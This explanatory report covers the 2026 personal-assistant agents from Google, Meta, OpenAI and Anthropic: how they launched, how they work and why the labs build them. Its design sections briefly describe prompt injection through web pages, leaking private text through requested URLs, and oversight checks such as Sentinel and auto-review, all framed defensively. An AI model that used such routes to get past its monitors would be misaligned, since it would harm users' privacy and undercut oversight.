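# General personal assistant agents from the major AI labs: the launches, the evidence so far, and whether they will last

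## What a general personal assistant agent is, and which labs have launched one

A general personal assistant agent, or personal agent for short, is an AI system that connects to a person's email, calendar, shopping and other accounts, keeps working between conversations, and carries out everyday tasks. It might find an appointment at a garage, chase a refund or buy a phone charger, and it asks its user before taking a sensitive step such as paying.

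Several major AI labs, the companies that train their own models at or near the frontier, launched a general personal assistant agent in 2026. Google presented Gemini Spark in May, Meta released Muse on 8 September, OpenAI released Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Muse was free for most uses from the start, while the others initially required a paid plan. By early December, Google was offering its agent free to adults in six countries, and OpenAI had added Dots to its $20 monthly plan worldwide.

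### Five tests for a personal agent

Companies apply the word "agent" to a great many things, from a scripted customer-service bot to a system that writes software overnight. Five tests narrow the field:

1. Range: the system takes on many kinds of task, at home and at work.
2. Action: it acts inside the user's accounts with outside services. It sends the email or makes the booking, where a lesser tool would write text for the user to copy.
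3. Background work: it carries on between conversations, on a schedule or when something changes.
4. Memory: it retains facts and preferences about its user and applies them later.
5. Access: an ordinary adult can get it, with no technical skill and at a price that many households already pay for software.

All five are matters of degree. Access is the least precise, because nobody has set the price above which a product no longer counts as a consumer product. The argument over which company came first depends largely on where that limit is set.

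A chatbot can help with many kinds of task and is easy to get, but it answers when someone writes to it and then stops. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, the current product page for the company's agent, says that standard chatbots "wait for a prompt", while the agent can start work or raise a matter unasked. The distinction has since become less clear. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users on every ChatGPT plan have been able since September to set up automations that start when something changes in certain connected apps, and since late October to connect iCloud mail and calendar and have ChatGPT update their events. A chatbot with those features acts in outside accounts and does a little background work. A personal agent combines such abilities in one continuing assistant that remembers what its user is trying to get done and looks for ways to help without being told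 each time.

The voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, were easy to get because they came with phones and cheap speakers, but they could only match a spoken command to a prepared function, such as starting a timer or playing a song. They could not work through an errand with several steps.

Coding agents are closer to general personal assistants. OpenAI's Codex, launched in May 2025, writes and repairs software for long stretches without supervision. In its cloud version, each task has an isolated workspace and continues while the user's computer is asleep. Codex is therefore very capable of working in the background and taking action, but only on one kind of task. The personal agents borrow directly from coding agents. Google runs Spark on the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and steps it through a job) from Antigravity, its platform for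 coding agents.

### OpenClaw, the forerunner from outside the labs

A hobby project first made the idea popular. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, published it as open-source code in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Users installed it on their own computers, linked it to a commercial model such as Anthropic's Claude, gave it access to files and accounts, and sent it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app. It kept notes about its user in plain text files and checked at timed intervals whether anything needed doing.

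In late January 2026 the project spread among developers unusually quickly for open-source software, and it soon had more than 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic objected that the project's name was too close to Claude. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw.

OpenClaw could handle a wide range of tasks, take actions, work in the background and remember things some months before any lab sold a product that did all four. But it was hard for many people to use, because installing it required the command line and careless configuration could expose passwords and private files to strangers. The labs' later products spare users this setup by running the agent on a cloud computer that the company maintains.

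In mid-February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents, while OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project under a foundation. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios article, treats the hiring as a major strategic push by OpenAI. It is less clear how much Dots, which appeared seven months later, draws on OpenClaw. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) names another OpenAI employee, Samir Ahmed, as the person who led the work on Dots.

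### Google: Gemini Spark, later Tasks

Google announced Spark in May at I/O, its annual developer conference. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) described a cloud-based agent that keeps working after its user shuts the laptop or locks the phone, and that is closely integrated with Gmail, Docs and the company's other office tools. In one example, Spark went through monthly credit card statements and flagged new or hidden subscription fees. In another, it watched an inbox for messages from a child's school, pulled out the deadlines and sent both parents a daily digest. Users chose whether to switch Spark on and which apps it could reach, and Google designed it to ask before it spent money or sent email.

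Testers had Spark that week. Days later, Android Authority (2026) reported the first public release, to US subscribers of AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan. According to *What's new for Gemini Spark* (Google, 2026), Google extended it to Ultra subscribers in most other countries on 14 July and to US subscribers of the cheaper AI Pro plan on 16 July. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reports that both releases started on 24 July, and a gradual release would explain the difference. Pro costs $20 a month and Ultra costs $100 to $200, according to *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* (Moon, 2026). Spark was not available on the free plan, or on any plan in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria.

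At the end of July, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced a further expansion and a feature that let Spark browse the web using accounts the user was already logged in to. *Gemini Spark* (Belfiore, 2026) put the total at 160 countries, not yet including France.

Google then began to drop the agent's name. In October, Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, found that Google had moved the agent to the home screen of the Gemini app, behind a button labelled "Task". The most important change for access came on 17 November, when Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced that Tasks in Gemini, the agent's new name, was free in six countries. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, lists the countries as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Elsewhere,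 Google still limits the agent to paying subscribers in selected countries.

In the United States, the November version can also telephone businesses and buy things through Google Pay. Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026) reports that this version runs on a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Steele retells an example from Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app. When a warning light came on in Woodward's minivan, the agent called two nearby dealerships and found a service appointment that fitted his calendar. This is an executive's anecdote about his own product, but it gives a fair idea of the errands Google has in mind.

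### Meta: Muse

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September as an iPhone and Android app and a website. People can also message it in WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described a product that looks like a text thread and lets users name their agent, give it an avatar and adjust how it talks.

Meta's launch text (2026) says Muse can run a single errand, such as sending an email or booking travel, or take on a goal, for which it draws up a plan and carries it out on its own. Meta says it can also open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, for instance to sell a car for more or lower a bill. It keeps working after the user closes the app and returns when something changes or when it needs approval. To illustrate Muse's memory, Meta describes a dinner party for which Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping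 list and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. The underlying model, Muse Spark, is unrelated to Google's agent despite the similar name.

Muse stood out for its price. Meta made it free "for most of what people need" and sold subscriptions to those who wanted more, while Google was charging at least $20 a month. By Meta's earnings call on 21 October, Muse was also available in Canada, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up an agent.

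### OpenAI: Dots

OpenAI introduced Dots at its developer conference, three weeks after Muse. Dots are built into ChatGPT, and each has a cloud computer. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own.

OpenAI at first limited Dots to adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, and excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users needed a desktop computer to create a dot. Pro starts at $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI did not count the first month's use against subscribers' allowances. On 28 October, it began letting US Pro users exchange text messages with their dot, which could also text them first when it had news.

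After a trial with some subscribers in November, OpenAI opened Dots to everyone on ChatGPT Plus, its $20 plan, on 2 December. It also extended them to the European countries left out of the first release (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI still doesn't list ChatGPT's free version or Go, its cheapest subscription, as eligible. Users can make purchases through ChatGPT's wallet only in the United States, and they approve each one.

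At the launch, Altman gave Ortiz two reasons for the restriction, which lasted nine weeks: the feature used a great deal of computing power, and a small release would show how people used it. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive had said in early November that mass release would require a breakthrough in efficiency, and that the company now says it has made one.

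### Anthropic: Claude Duet

Claude Duet is the narrowest of the four. Anthropic (2026) lists it in its release notes under 21 October as a research preview, meaning a product the company is still trying out. Anthropic built it for professionals and small business owners. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes a typical use, in which Duet looks through connected accounts, finds unpaid invoices and drafts the reminders before anyone asks. It sends a briefing each morning and a message when it has finished something or needs a decision. It carries over the user's existing memories and app connections from Claude.

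Subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans had to join a waitlist, and Anthropic's business customers had to wait longer. Anthropic did not say what Duet would cost after the preview. Duet draws on the same usage limits as ordinary conversations with Claude. Continual checks would use up a subscriber's quota much faster, so Anthropic has Duet check accounts every few hours.

### The four products against the five tests

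The scores below reflect what each company built its product to do, not how well the product does it. For memory, nearly all the available information comes from the companies' own descriptions. Android Authority, for example, could only relay Google's statement that Spark learns its user's preferences with use.

| Product | Range | Action | Background work | Memory | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
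| Gemini Spark, now Tasks in Gemini (Google) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late May: top US plan only. Mid-July: $20 a month in the US. 17 November: free in six countries |
| Muse (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 September: mostly free, in the US. Canada by 21 October |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 29 September: from $100 a month. 2 December: $20 a month, worldwide |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Partly: mainly office and business administration | Partly: mainly drafts and follow-ups | Yes, with checks every few hours | Yes, shared with Claude | Limited: waitlist for paying subscribers |

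### Which came first

When Meta announced Muse in 2026, Google had been selling its own personal agent, Spark, in the United States for more than three months, and for nearly eight weeks at $20. Spark already worked in the background, across connected accounts and on many kinds of task. The subtitle of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone", is therefore wrong if it means the first personal agent from a major lab.

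The claim is more defensible if the emphasis is on "for everyone". If a product must be free to count as open to ordinary consumers, Muse came first and Google followed ten weeks later, although Muse was available in only one country on 8 September. If a product costing $20 a month also counts, Spark was first, in mid-July. If the price doesn't matter, Spark was first in late May.

Looser definitions make the date even earlier. Before Spark, Google had an experimental feature for US Ultra subscribers. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes it as a way to sort email, rearrange a calendar or book a restaurant under the user's supervision. OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent did comparable work in 2025. These count as personal agents only if background work is not required. OpenClaw would also qualify without the access requirement. No lab's product met all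 five requirements before 2026, but on any sensible reading of the access requirement, at least one did by 8 September.

### Other entrants

Grok Bot can reasonably be counted as a fifth lab product, because it comes from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which trains its own Grok models. According to ClawBeat's summary, its agents run continuously on dedicated cloud computers and sign in to the user's apps. Fortune reported that Musk said in early November that Grok Bot's costs were unsustainably high.

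Instinct, a start-up, asks for more of its users' data than the labs do. According to ClawBeat, it connects to email, messages, location, audio and screen contents, has its own email addresses and can make phone calls. Forlini still named it alongside Muse as a rival to Dots on 2 December.

Apple has been promising a more capable Siri since June 2024, when it showed a version that could use personal information and act across apps. It postponed that version in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support the next Siri, and by September ClawBeat counted a rebuilt Siri among the contenders. Apple's advantage is that Siri comes with the phone.

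Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, in February 2025 and opened it to all US customers a year later, at no extra charge for Prime members. It can book a restaurant table or order groceries in conversation. It is still used mainly through smart speakers at home and is geared towards spoken requests.

In China, the big consumer platforms have taken the lead. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, showed a phone on which its Doubao assistant could operate other companies' apps by reading and tapping the screen. Several of those companies soon restricted it. Alibaba took a safer route in January 2026 by connecting its Qwen assistant to services that it or its affiliates already ran, including the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay, so that Qwen could order food or arrange travel. The two assistants can act for the user across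 many kinds of tasks, but background work was less prominent in both launches.

### What forecasters had expected

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave one of the clearer early forecasts in his November 2023 essay *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. He expected that within five years people would tell a device what they wanted instead of choosing among apps. The agents he described make suggestions before anyone asks, work across applications and remember what their users do, a description that closely fits Spark or Muse. Such products existed two years before his deadline, but his larger prediction, that agents would replace apps by late 2028, has not yet come true.

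*AI 2027*, a widely read month-by-month scenario of AI progress that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants in mid-2025. A user could tell one to order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet, and the agent would ask for confirmation before buying anything. *AI 2027* also predicted that these products would be unreliable and "struggle to get widespread usage", and that the best performance would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

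The scenario described 2025 well. In July of that year OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which had much the same abilities and also asked before making a purchase. The always-on products came about a year later, and the scenario was partly right about them. Google and OpenAI did start with subscribers paying $100 a month or more, but Google's agent reached the $20 plan in under two months and OpenAI's in about nine weeks, while Meta's was free for most people. The forecast of low usage is harder to judge. More than 10 million people set up Muse in its first six weeks, which counts against the forecast, but setting up an agent takes only a few minutes and is weak evidence that someone still relies on it a month later.

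## How the current agents work, from connected accounts to approved purchases

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have built agents that work in much the same way. The user connects some accounts and sets limits. A language model then runs on a computer in the company's data centre, starting when a timer goes off or a message arrives. It reads what it needs, works out a plan and carries it out through the connected apps or in a web browser. It asks the user before a sensitive step, keeps notes for next time and reports what it did. The companies differ mainly in how they check the agent's actions, protect passwords and let the agent make payments.

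### Connecting accounts and setting limits

For a service such as Gmail, the user normally signs in on the service's own page and agrees to a list of permissions. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software uses instead of the password. The token covers only the listed permissions, and the user can cancel it later. Reading mail and sending mail are separate permissions. Meta lets Muse users allow reading without sending, and change or withdraw access at any time.

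The token determines what the agent is able to do, while other settings determine what it may do without asking. ChatGPT's default for connected apps is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI extended that default to new health connections in September, saying that more than 70% of people using its health feature already let ChatGPT draw on their data without asking each time. Under this setting, ChatGPT can consult someone's exercise records whenever they are relevant, but it must ask before emailing a training plan based on them to a running partner. For Dots, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences about what the agent may do. A freelancer might want a rule that the agent must show them every message to a client before sending it.

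### The model and its cloud computer

A language model on its own only turns input into output. The harness around it makes it an agent. At the start of a job, the harness gives the model the user's goal, relevant notes from memory and a list of available tools, such as searching a mailbox or opening a web page. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the job is done or the model needs an answer from the user.

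The agent does all this on a cloud computer, which also gives it a browser and file storage. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that users can open their dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. With permission, a dot can also work on its owner's laptop.

"Always-on" is a loose description of these agents, because the model does no work between runs. Only saved material persists, such as its notes, files, unfinished tasks and the times when the harness should start it again.

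### What sets the agent going

An agent can start work when the user asks, at a set time or when something happens in a connected account. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's task feature, which is separate from Dots, can start a task in response to events such as new Gmail messages, new messages in a Slack channel and activity on proposed code changes in GitHub.

Events and timed checks suit different jobs. An agent triggered by an event responds quickly and uses no computing power while it waits, but it depends on the other service sending a notice. A shop does not normally notify an AI company when it cuts a price, so the agent has to check, which uses computing power each time even if nothing has changed. Anthropic's compromise of checking accounts every few hours is good enough for an unpaid invoice, but would be much less useful for a flight cancelled an hour before departure.

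### Acting through apps and web pages

An app connection is the more dependable way for an agent to act. To add a meeting to a calendar, the model fills in named fields for the title, time and guests, and the calendar service returns a confirmation or an error. According to Riley, Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps this way.

That still leaves out most shops, clinics and town councils, so the agent operates their websites itself. OpenAI explained the method in its help pages for ChatGPT agent, the 2025 forerunner of Dots. The system took a screenshot of its browser window, used it to choose what to click or type, and then took another to see what had happened. The screenshots also helped it correct its errors. The method works in principle on any site a person can use, but it takes many small steps, and a pop-up or a redesigned form can disrupt it.

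Some websites now offer a route between the two. Since the end of August, ChatGPT's desktop app has been able to use tools that a supported website provides within the page, such as a search function that the model can call directly. OpenAI released this for its work and coding features, and the usual confirmations before sensitive actions still apply. In the United States, Google's agent can also phone businesses, which is useful when they take bookings only by phone.

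### Memory

The model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the harness has to save facts about the user and supply the right ones later. Supplying all of them would be slow and expensive, and would make the useful ones harder to pick out. The system has to choose what to save, find the relevant notes when a task begins, and replace outdated ones.

According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how its user likes to work. Muse builds its notes from conversations, and a user can tell it to forget something specific.

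*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of memory with 500 questions whose answers are contained in long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant. Some questions ask for a single fact. Others require the assistant to combine several conversations, work out when something happened, use the newer of two conflicting facts, or recognise that the user never gave the information. Commercial assistants and models that accept long inputs lost about 30% in accuracy when they had to recall facts across sustained interactions. The systems tested date from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so we can't use this figure to judge how well Muse or Dots remember. The categories are still a good list of what can go wrong. For example, an agent may send a parcel to an old address because it missed an update, or make up a clothing size that the user never gave.

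Such mistakes matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because a false note in an agent's memory can affect every later task that draws on it, whereas a chatbot's misunderstanding often ends with the conversation.

### Asking for approval and reporting back

The agents typically ask for approval before sending an email or spending money. They generally read, search and draft without asking, because the user can discard a bad draft but can't take back a sent message.

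Asking users to approve more actions does not always give them more control. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Most of what a good agent proposes should be acceptable, so a high approval rate is not in itself a bad sign. But someone who has approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic responded with a mode that automates the safer approvals. Developers of an agent that handles a household's email must also decide which steps need approval, and its users are less likely than programmers to know what a request involves.

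Users also need to see what the agent did in the steps that didn't require approval. Muse's audit trail shows what it has done and what it plans to do. OpenAI added an activity view to Dots in December, and Ortiz reports that users can monitor background work there and stop or redirect it. Seeing plans is especially useful because the user can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

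### A worked example: the $300 television

In an example from OpenAI's announcement of the wider release of Dots, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The example is only one sentence long, but the likely steps can be inferred from what else OpenAI has published about Dots. Suppose the user paid $1,300 on 9 November, and the store advertises the same set for $1,000 on 27 November.

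The user has connected an email account and has never mentioned the television. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley reports that the dot's connections to the user's apps are read-only then, so it cannot send messages or change anything. It can still find the receipt, which gives the store, model number, price, date and order number. It can then open the store's website and find the lower price.

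The dot now has to infer several things that the receipt and the shop page don't state. It must check that the two televisions are the same model, since manufacturers often sell near-identical sets whose model numbers differ by a letter or two. The $1,000 price may be for a refurbished set, for members of a loyalty scheme or from an outside seller using the store's website. The user may also have returned the television last week, and if the dot misses the email that shows this, it will propose a refund on something the user no longer owns.

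The agent then has to read the store's price-match policy. The policy may cover competitors' prices but not the store's own later sales. Many stores set a time limit, often around two weeks, so 18 days could be too late. Some suspend price matching around Black Friday, which in 2026 fell on 27 November. An agent that read the page carelessly would find the word "refund" and miss an exclusion. The page could also contain a prompt injection, though this is less likely on a well-known store's site than in an email from a stranger.

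If the claim still looks sound, the dot can draft it without asking. It has to ask before sending it, because doing so shares order details with the store and makes a claim in the user's name. A good approval request would give both prices, the relevant line of the policy, the claim deadline, and the exact text for the store. A shorter request, such as "Shall I get you $300 back?", would be easier to read but wouldn't give the user enough information to judge whether the claim was valid.

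Once the user agrees, the dot signs in to the store, perhaps through ChatGPT's password manager, and fills in the form. Before the dot submits it, the action must pass a separate check that OpenAI calls auto-review. The store may still refuse a price adjustment and suggest that the customer return the television and buy it again. The customer would then have to pack up a large screen and pay another $1,000 before the first refund arrived. Since the user agreed only to a refund request, the dot should get new approval before acting on this proposal.

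After the dot submits the form, the store may take a week to reply and may ask for a photograph or a serial number. The dot needs to save the state of the claim, resume when the email arrives and check that the money has reached the card. It should report "requested" and "refunded" as different results. It might also save that this user likes to hear about price drops, but one approval is weak evidence for that, since someone who was glad to recover $300 may not want a message about saving $4.

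### How the designs differ

Muse and Dots differ most clearly in where each company places the second check on its agent's actions. Each Muse user's agent, data and stored credentials are kept on a separate virtual machine that other users' agents cannot reach. Another agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but is isolated from Muse at the system level. Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user when it needs permission. In Dots, auto-review covers actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern.

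As described, Meta's check covers more. An agent can leak private text just by opening a web page, because it can put the text in the address it requests, and a check on all outgoing traffic might catch that. OpenAI's check targets the steps most likely to do harm, which should mean fewer delays and false alarms, but the system has to recognise those steps. OpenAI's read-only rule for unassigned work is simpler and probably more robust, because even an agent that makes a serious mistake cannot send email through a connection that only allows reading. OpenAI tells users to review important work because dots "can still make mistakes".

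Meta says that Muse can use passwords and other credentials without seeing them, including any that the user types into Muse's browser. Mathrubhumi (2026) describes surrogate tokens and encrypted vaults, with the model handling a stand-in while other software supplies the real secret. With this setup, a malicious web page cannot get the model to repeat a password, because the password is never in the model's input. The page might still get the model to misuse an account it is already signed in to, so Muse still needs Sentinel. Dots can sign in through ChatGPT's own password manager or the commercial manager 1Password. In September, Meta listed 1Password support for Muse as still to come.

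Meta's and OpenAI's agents both pay with a substitute for the user's real card details. Muse checks out with Link, Stripe's payment service, which generates a single-use card number, so a number stolen from the shop would be useless. In ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and chosen card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI supplies a substitute payment credential, so neither the dot nor the shop receives the card details, and the user keeps the card's rewards. OpenAI warns that some websites may not support purchases by agents. It also advises users to look for the shop's own confirmation, because approving a purchase does not prove that the order went through.

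Neither method stops an agent from choosing the wrong item. Muse offers extra protection because Link covers eligible purchases against loss, damage and price drops, and provides free returns. If Muse had bought the television, the buyer might have claimed the $300 from Link without arguing with the store.

Duet has a more modest design. It builds on what a subscriber already has in Claude, so existing customers can set it up easily. The drawback is that Duet and chat share a quota, as Shao describes. Heavy chat use leaves less for Duet, and Duet's checks leave less for chat even when they find nothing.

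Google's main advantage is that it owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets, while Muse and Dots have to connect to them from outside. Google's agent can handle a request such as "put the school's deadlines in a spreadsheet and email it to my husband" entirely within Google's software. The advantage is smaller for someone who uses Outlook and keeps files in Dropbox.

| | Muse | Dots | Duet | Spark, now Tasks in Gemini |
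|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background work | Continues after the app is closed; returns when something changes | Continues between conversations; read-only app access when it has no task | Checks accounts every few hours | Continues with the laptop shut or the phone locked |
| Checks before acting | Sentinel on all internet traffic; user approves sensitive steps | Auto-review and monitoring; user approves according to settings | Messages the user when it needs a decision | Asks before spending money or sending email |
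| Memory | Learns from conversations; forgets on request | Starts from ChatGPT's memory | Uses Claude's existing memories | Learns preferences with use, according to Google |
| Payment | One-time card through Link | ChatGPT Wallet, in the US | None in Shao's account | Google Pay, in the US |
| Reports to the user | App or WhatsApp; audit trail | ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams; activity view | Morning briefing and messages | Gemini app |

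### Why volunteering help is harder than answering

When someone asks a chatbot a question, they choose the subject, show that they want help, and are ready to read the answer. A proactive agent starts without a question, so it has to work out which of hundreds of emails, appointments and purchases matters, whether the user already knows about it, and whether to speak now, wait or say nothing.

Even an accurate system is annoying because important events are rare. Suppose an agent scans 100 emails a day and two of them deserve an alert. If it catches 90% of the important emails and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will send an average of 1.8 useful alerts and 4.9 useless ones a day, so nearly three-quarters of its alerts will be useless. To make half its alerts useful while catching the same share of important emails, it would have to wrongly flag less than 2% of the others.

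Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out a way to reason about the decision in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system, LookOut, read email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule the meetings people mentioned in it. Horvitz's idea was to weigh the chance that the user wants help against the costs of being wrong. Let B be the benefit of offering help that the user wants, compared with staying silent, and let C be the cost of offering help that the user doesn't want. An offer is worth making when the probability that the user wants it is higher than

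p* = C / (B + C).

In the television example, suppose the user values the attention needed to read a message at $2. A wanted message about a successful $300 claim is then worth a net $298, and an unwanted one loses $2. The agent should send the message if the chance that the user wants it is above 2/300, which is less than 1%. For a saving of $3, the net benefit is only $1 and the threshold rises to 67%.

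The same reasoning explains why an agent should usually ask before it acts. Suppose that answering a question takes $2 worth of the user's attention, and that filing an unwanted claim causes a problem with the store that costs the user $100. Compared with asking, filing without asking saves $2 if the user wants the claim and loses $98 if the user doesn't. The agent should therefore file without asking only if it is more than 98% sure that the user wants the claim. Between 1% and 98%, it should ask, and below 1%, it should do nothing. Horvitz's framework has the same three zones: doing nothing, opening a dialogue and acting. An approval request is a form of his dialogue.

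The numbers are hard to find. An interruption is a minor nuisance to someone waiting for a bus and a serious one to someone giving a talk. Horvitz found that timing mattered in LookOut too, as people with longer emails to read wanted more time before it offered help.

Lu, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models judge such moments in *Proactive Agent*. They recorded people's computer activity and used it to generate realistic streams of events in programming, writing and daily life. At each point a model could propose a task or stay silent. Annotators marked which proposals they would accept, and the researchers trained another model to imitate those judgements. They then trained models to make better proposals, using a dataset of 6,790 events. One of these models scored highest of all those tested, with an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 combines the share of proposals that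 are welcome with the share of occasions for help that the model catches.

Training clearly improved the results, but the models still often made bad offers or missed chances. Those models are now at least two generations old, and today's agents can use far more information about their users. The benchmark also scored each offer separately, so it did not measure the irritation that builds up over weeks of offers.

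*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro, Arawjo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 18 people programmed with an assistant that only answered prompts and with versions that offered help unasked. The proactive versions made people more efficient but also disrupted their work. The disruption was milder when the assistant showed what it was doing and kept its comments next to the relevant code. The sample was small and the task was programming, but the result suggests that better presentation can make an agent's interruptions less disruptive even when its judgement is no better.

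Duet's morning briefing applies the same principle. One message covering ten small matters takes far less attention than ten messages, so the agent can include some it is unsure about. But batching delays everything, so the agent needs another way to send urgent items. Dots can text their users at any time, which is better than a briefing for reporting a cancelled train but worse for a mildly interesting price cut.

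Feedback should help an agent learn its user's limits, but it reveals unnecessary alerts more often than missed ones. A dismissed alert is evidence that the agent spoke too readily, but if the agent stays silent about a $300 refund and the deadline passes, the user will probably never find out and so can't correct it. An agent that learns only from dismissed alerts will therefore tend to become too quiet.

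## Why the labs are building personal agents: the case that they will last

The heads of these companies expect personal agents to become as ordinary as email, and some have explained why at length. Meta (2026) told investors on its first-quarter earnings call that it was building one. Zuckerberg predicted that products that help individuals pursue their own aims would be among the "most important and valuable products of all time". Optimists base their case on what an agent would do for its user and what the company that supplies it would gain.

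### What the companies promise users

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg described an agent that works around the clock on a person's relationships, health, career, finances and home. His examples are domestic. His agent monitors his sleep and comments on his training, and each weekend it plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. Fortune reporter Osmonbekov (2026) contrasted this with the agents other labs were releasing to automate work.

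One argument in the essay for why people might want a personal agent is that it can take initiative. Zuckerberg wrote that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the valuable things a superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability) could invent to help with that person's goals. On this view, most of a chatbot's capacity goes unused between questions. But Zuckerberg was writing about invention, and the number of useful household chores is surely more limited.

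His other argument is about power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. The same reasoning applies to everyday disputes, such as a passenger arguing with an airline's AI system, who might do better with an agent of their own. Meta also provides agents to businesses, and according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), more than a million businesses were using them each week to talk to customers or complete sales.

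Altman made a lighter pitch for Dots. "It's like an AI helper that always has your back," he said at the launch, as quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. He compared using one to delegating work to an engineer or a chief of staff. *Claude Duet*, Anthropic's product page for its agent, promises to get people "back to what needs you". Google's May announcement made much the same offer to parents tired of searching their inboxes for school deadlines.

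### Becoming the first place people turn

Most errands begin at a search engine, a shop's app or a phone number someone already has. The company that runs the starting point can influence which business gets the customer, and businesses pay well for that influence. An agent that handles the whole errand could replace all these starting points. If people also settle on one agent for most errands and let it choose among sellers, its owner will hold a position much like Google's in search.

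OpenAI has come close to stating this aim. At its developer conference in October 2025, it presented ChatGPT as something like an operating system, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Debuts Features That Make ChatGPT More Like an OS* (2025). Altman showed Spotify, Zillow and other apps responding to commands inside a chat, and OpenAI offered developers access to more than 800 million users. Its later design choices fit the same plan. Ortiz reports that the redesigned mobile app puts Dots in the bottom tab bar. Google similarly brought its agent to the Gemini home screen in October.

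Meta wants people to be able to use its agent without taking out their phone. 字母榜's *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (2026), a Chinese article on Meta's October earnings call, reports that Meta plans to bring Muse to smart glasses in November and deliver a dedicated device called Charm in December.

The labs are clearly competing to become part of people's daily habits. The claim that they also want to control which sellers people find comes from commentators. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, points out that shoppers who let Muse browse for them would give Meta more influence over where they spend their money. Meta's plan would have this effect whether or not it is Meta's motive.

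### Making it costly to leave

An agent should become more useful as it learns its user's habits and connects to more accounts. A new agent from another company would have to start from scratch. Someone who has spent a year correcting an agent about shoe sizes, seat preferences and which cousin is vegetarian has a reason to stay, even if a rival's model is slightly better.

Zuckerberg made the first half of this argument to investors early in the year. He said that much of an agent's value comes from what it can see of its user's particular circumstances, according to TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg teases agentic commerce tools and major AI rollout in 2026*. He listed people's history, interests, content and relationships, and Meta already has a lot of information about all of these. Anthropic and OpenAI apply the same idea by starting Duet and Dots with memories from their chatbots. Anthropic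 also promises on its product page that a subscriber's skills (saved instructions for particular jobs) will be available from the first message.

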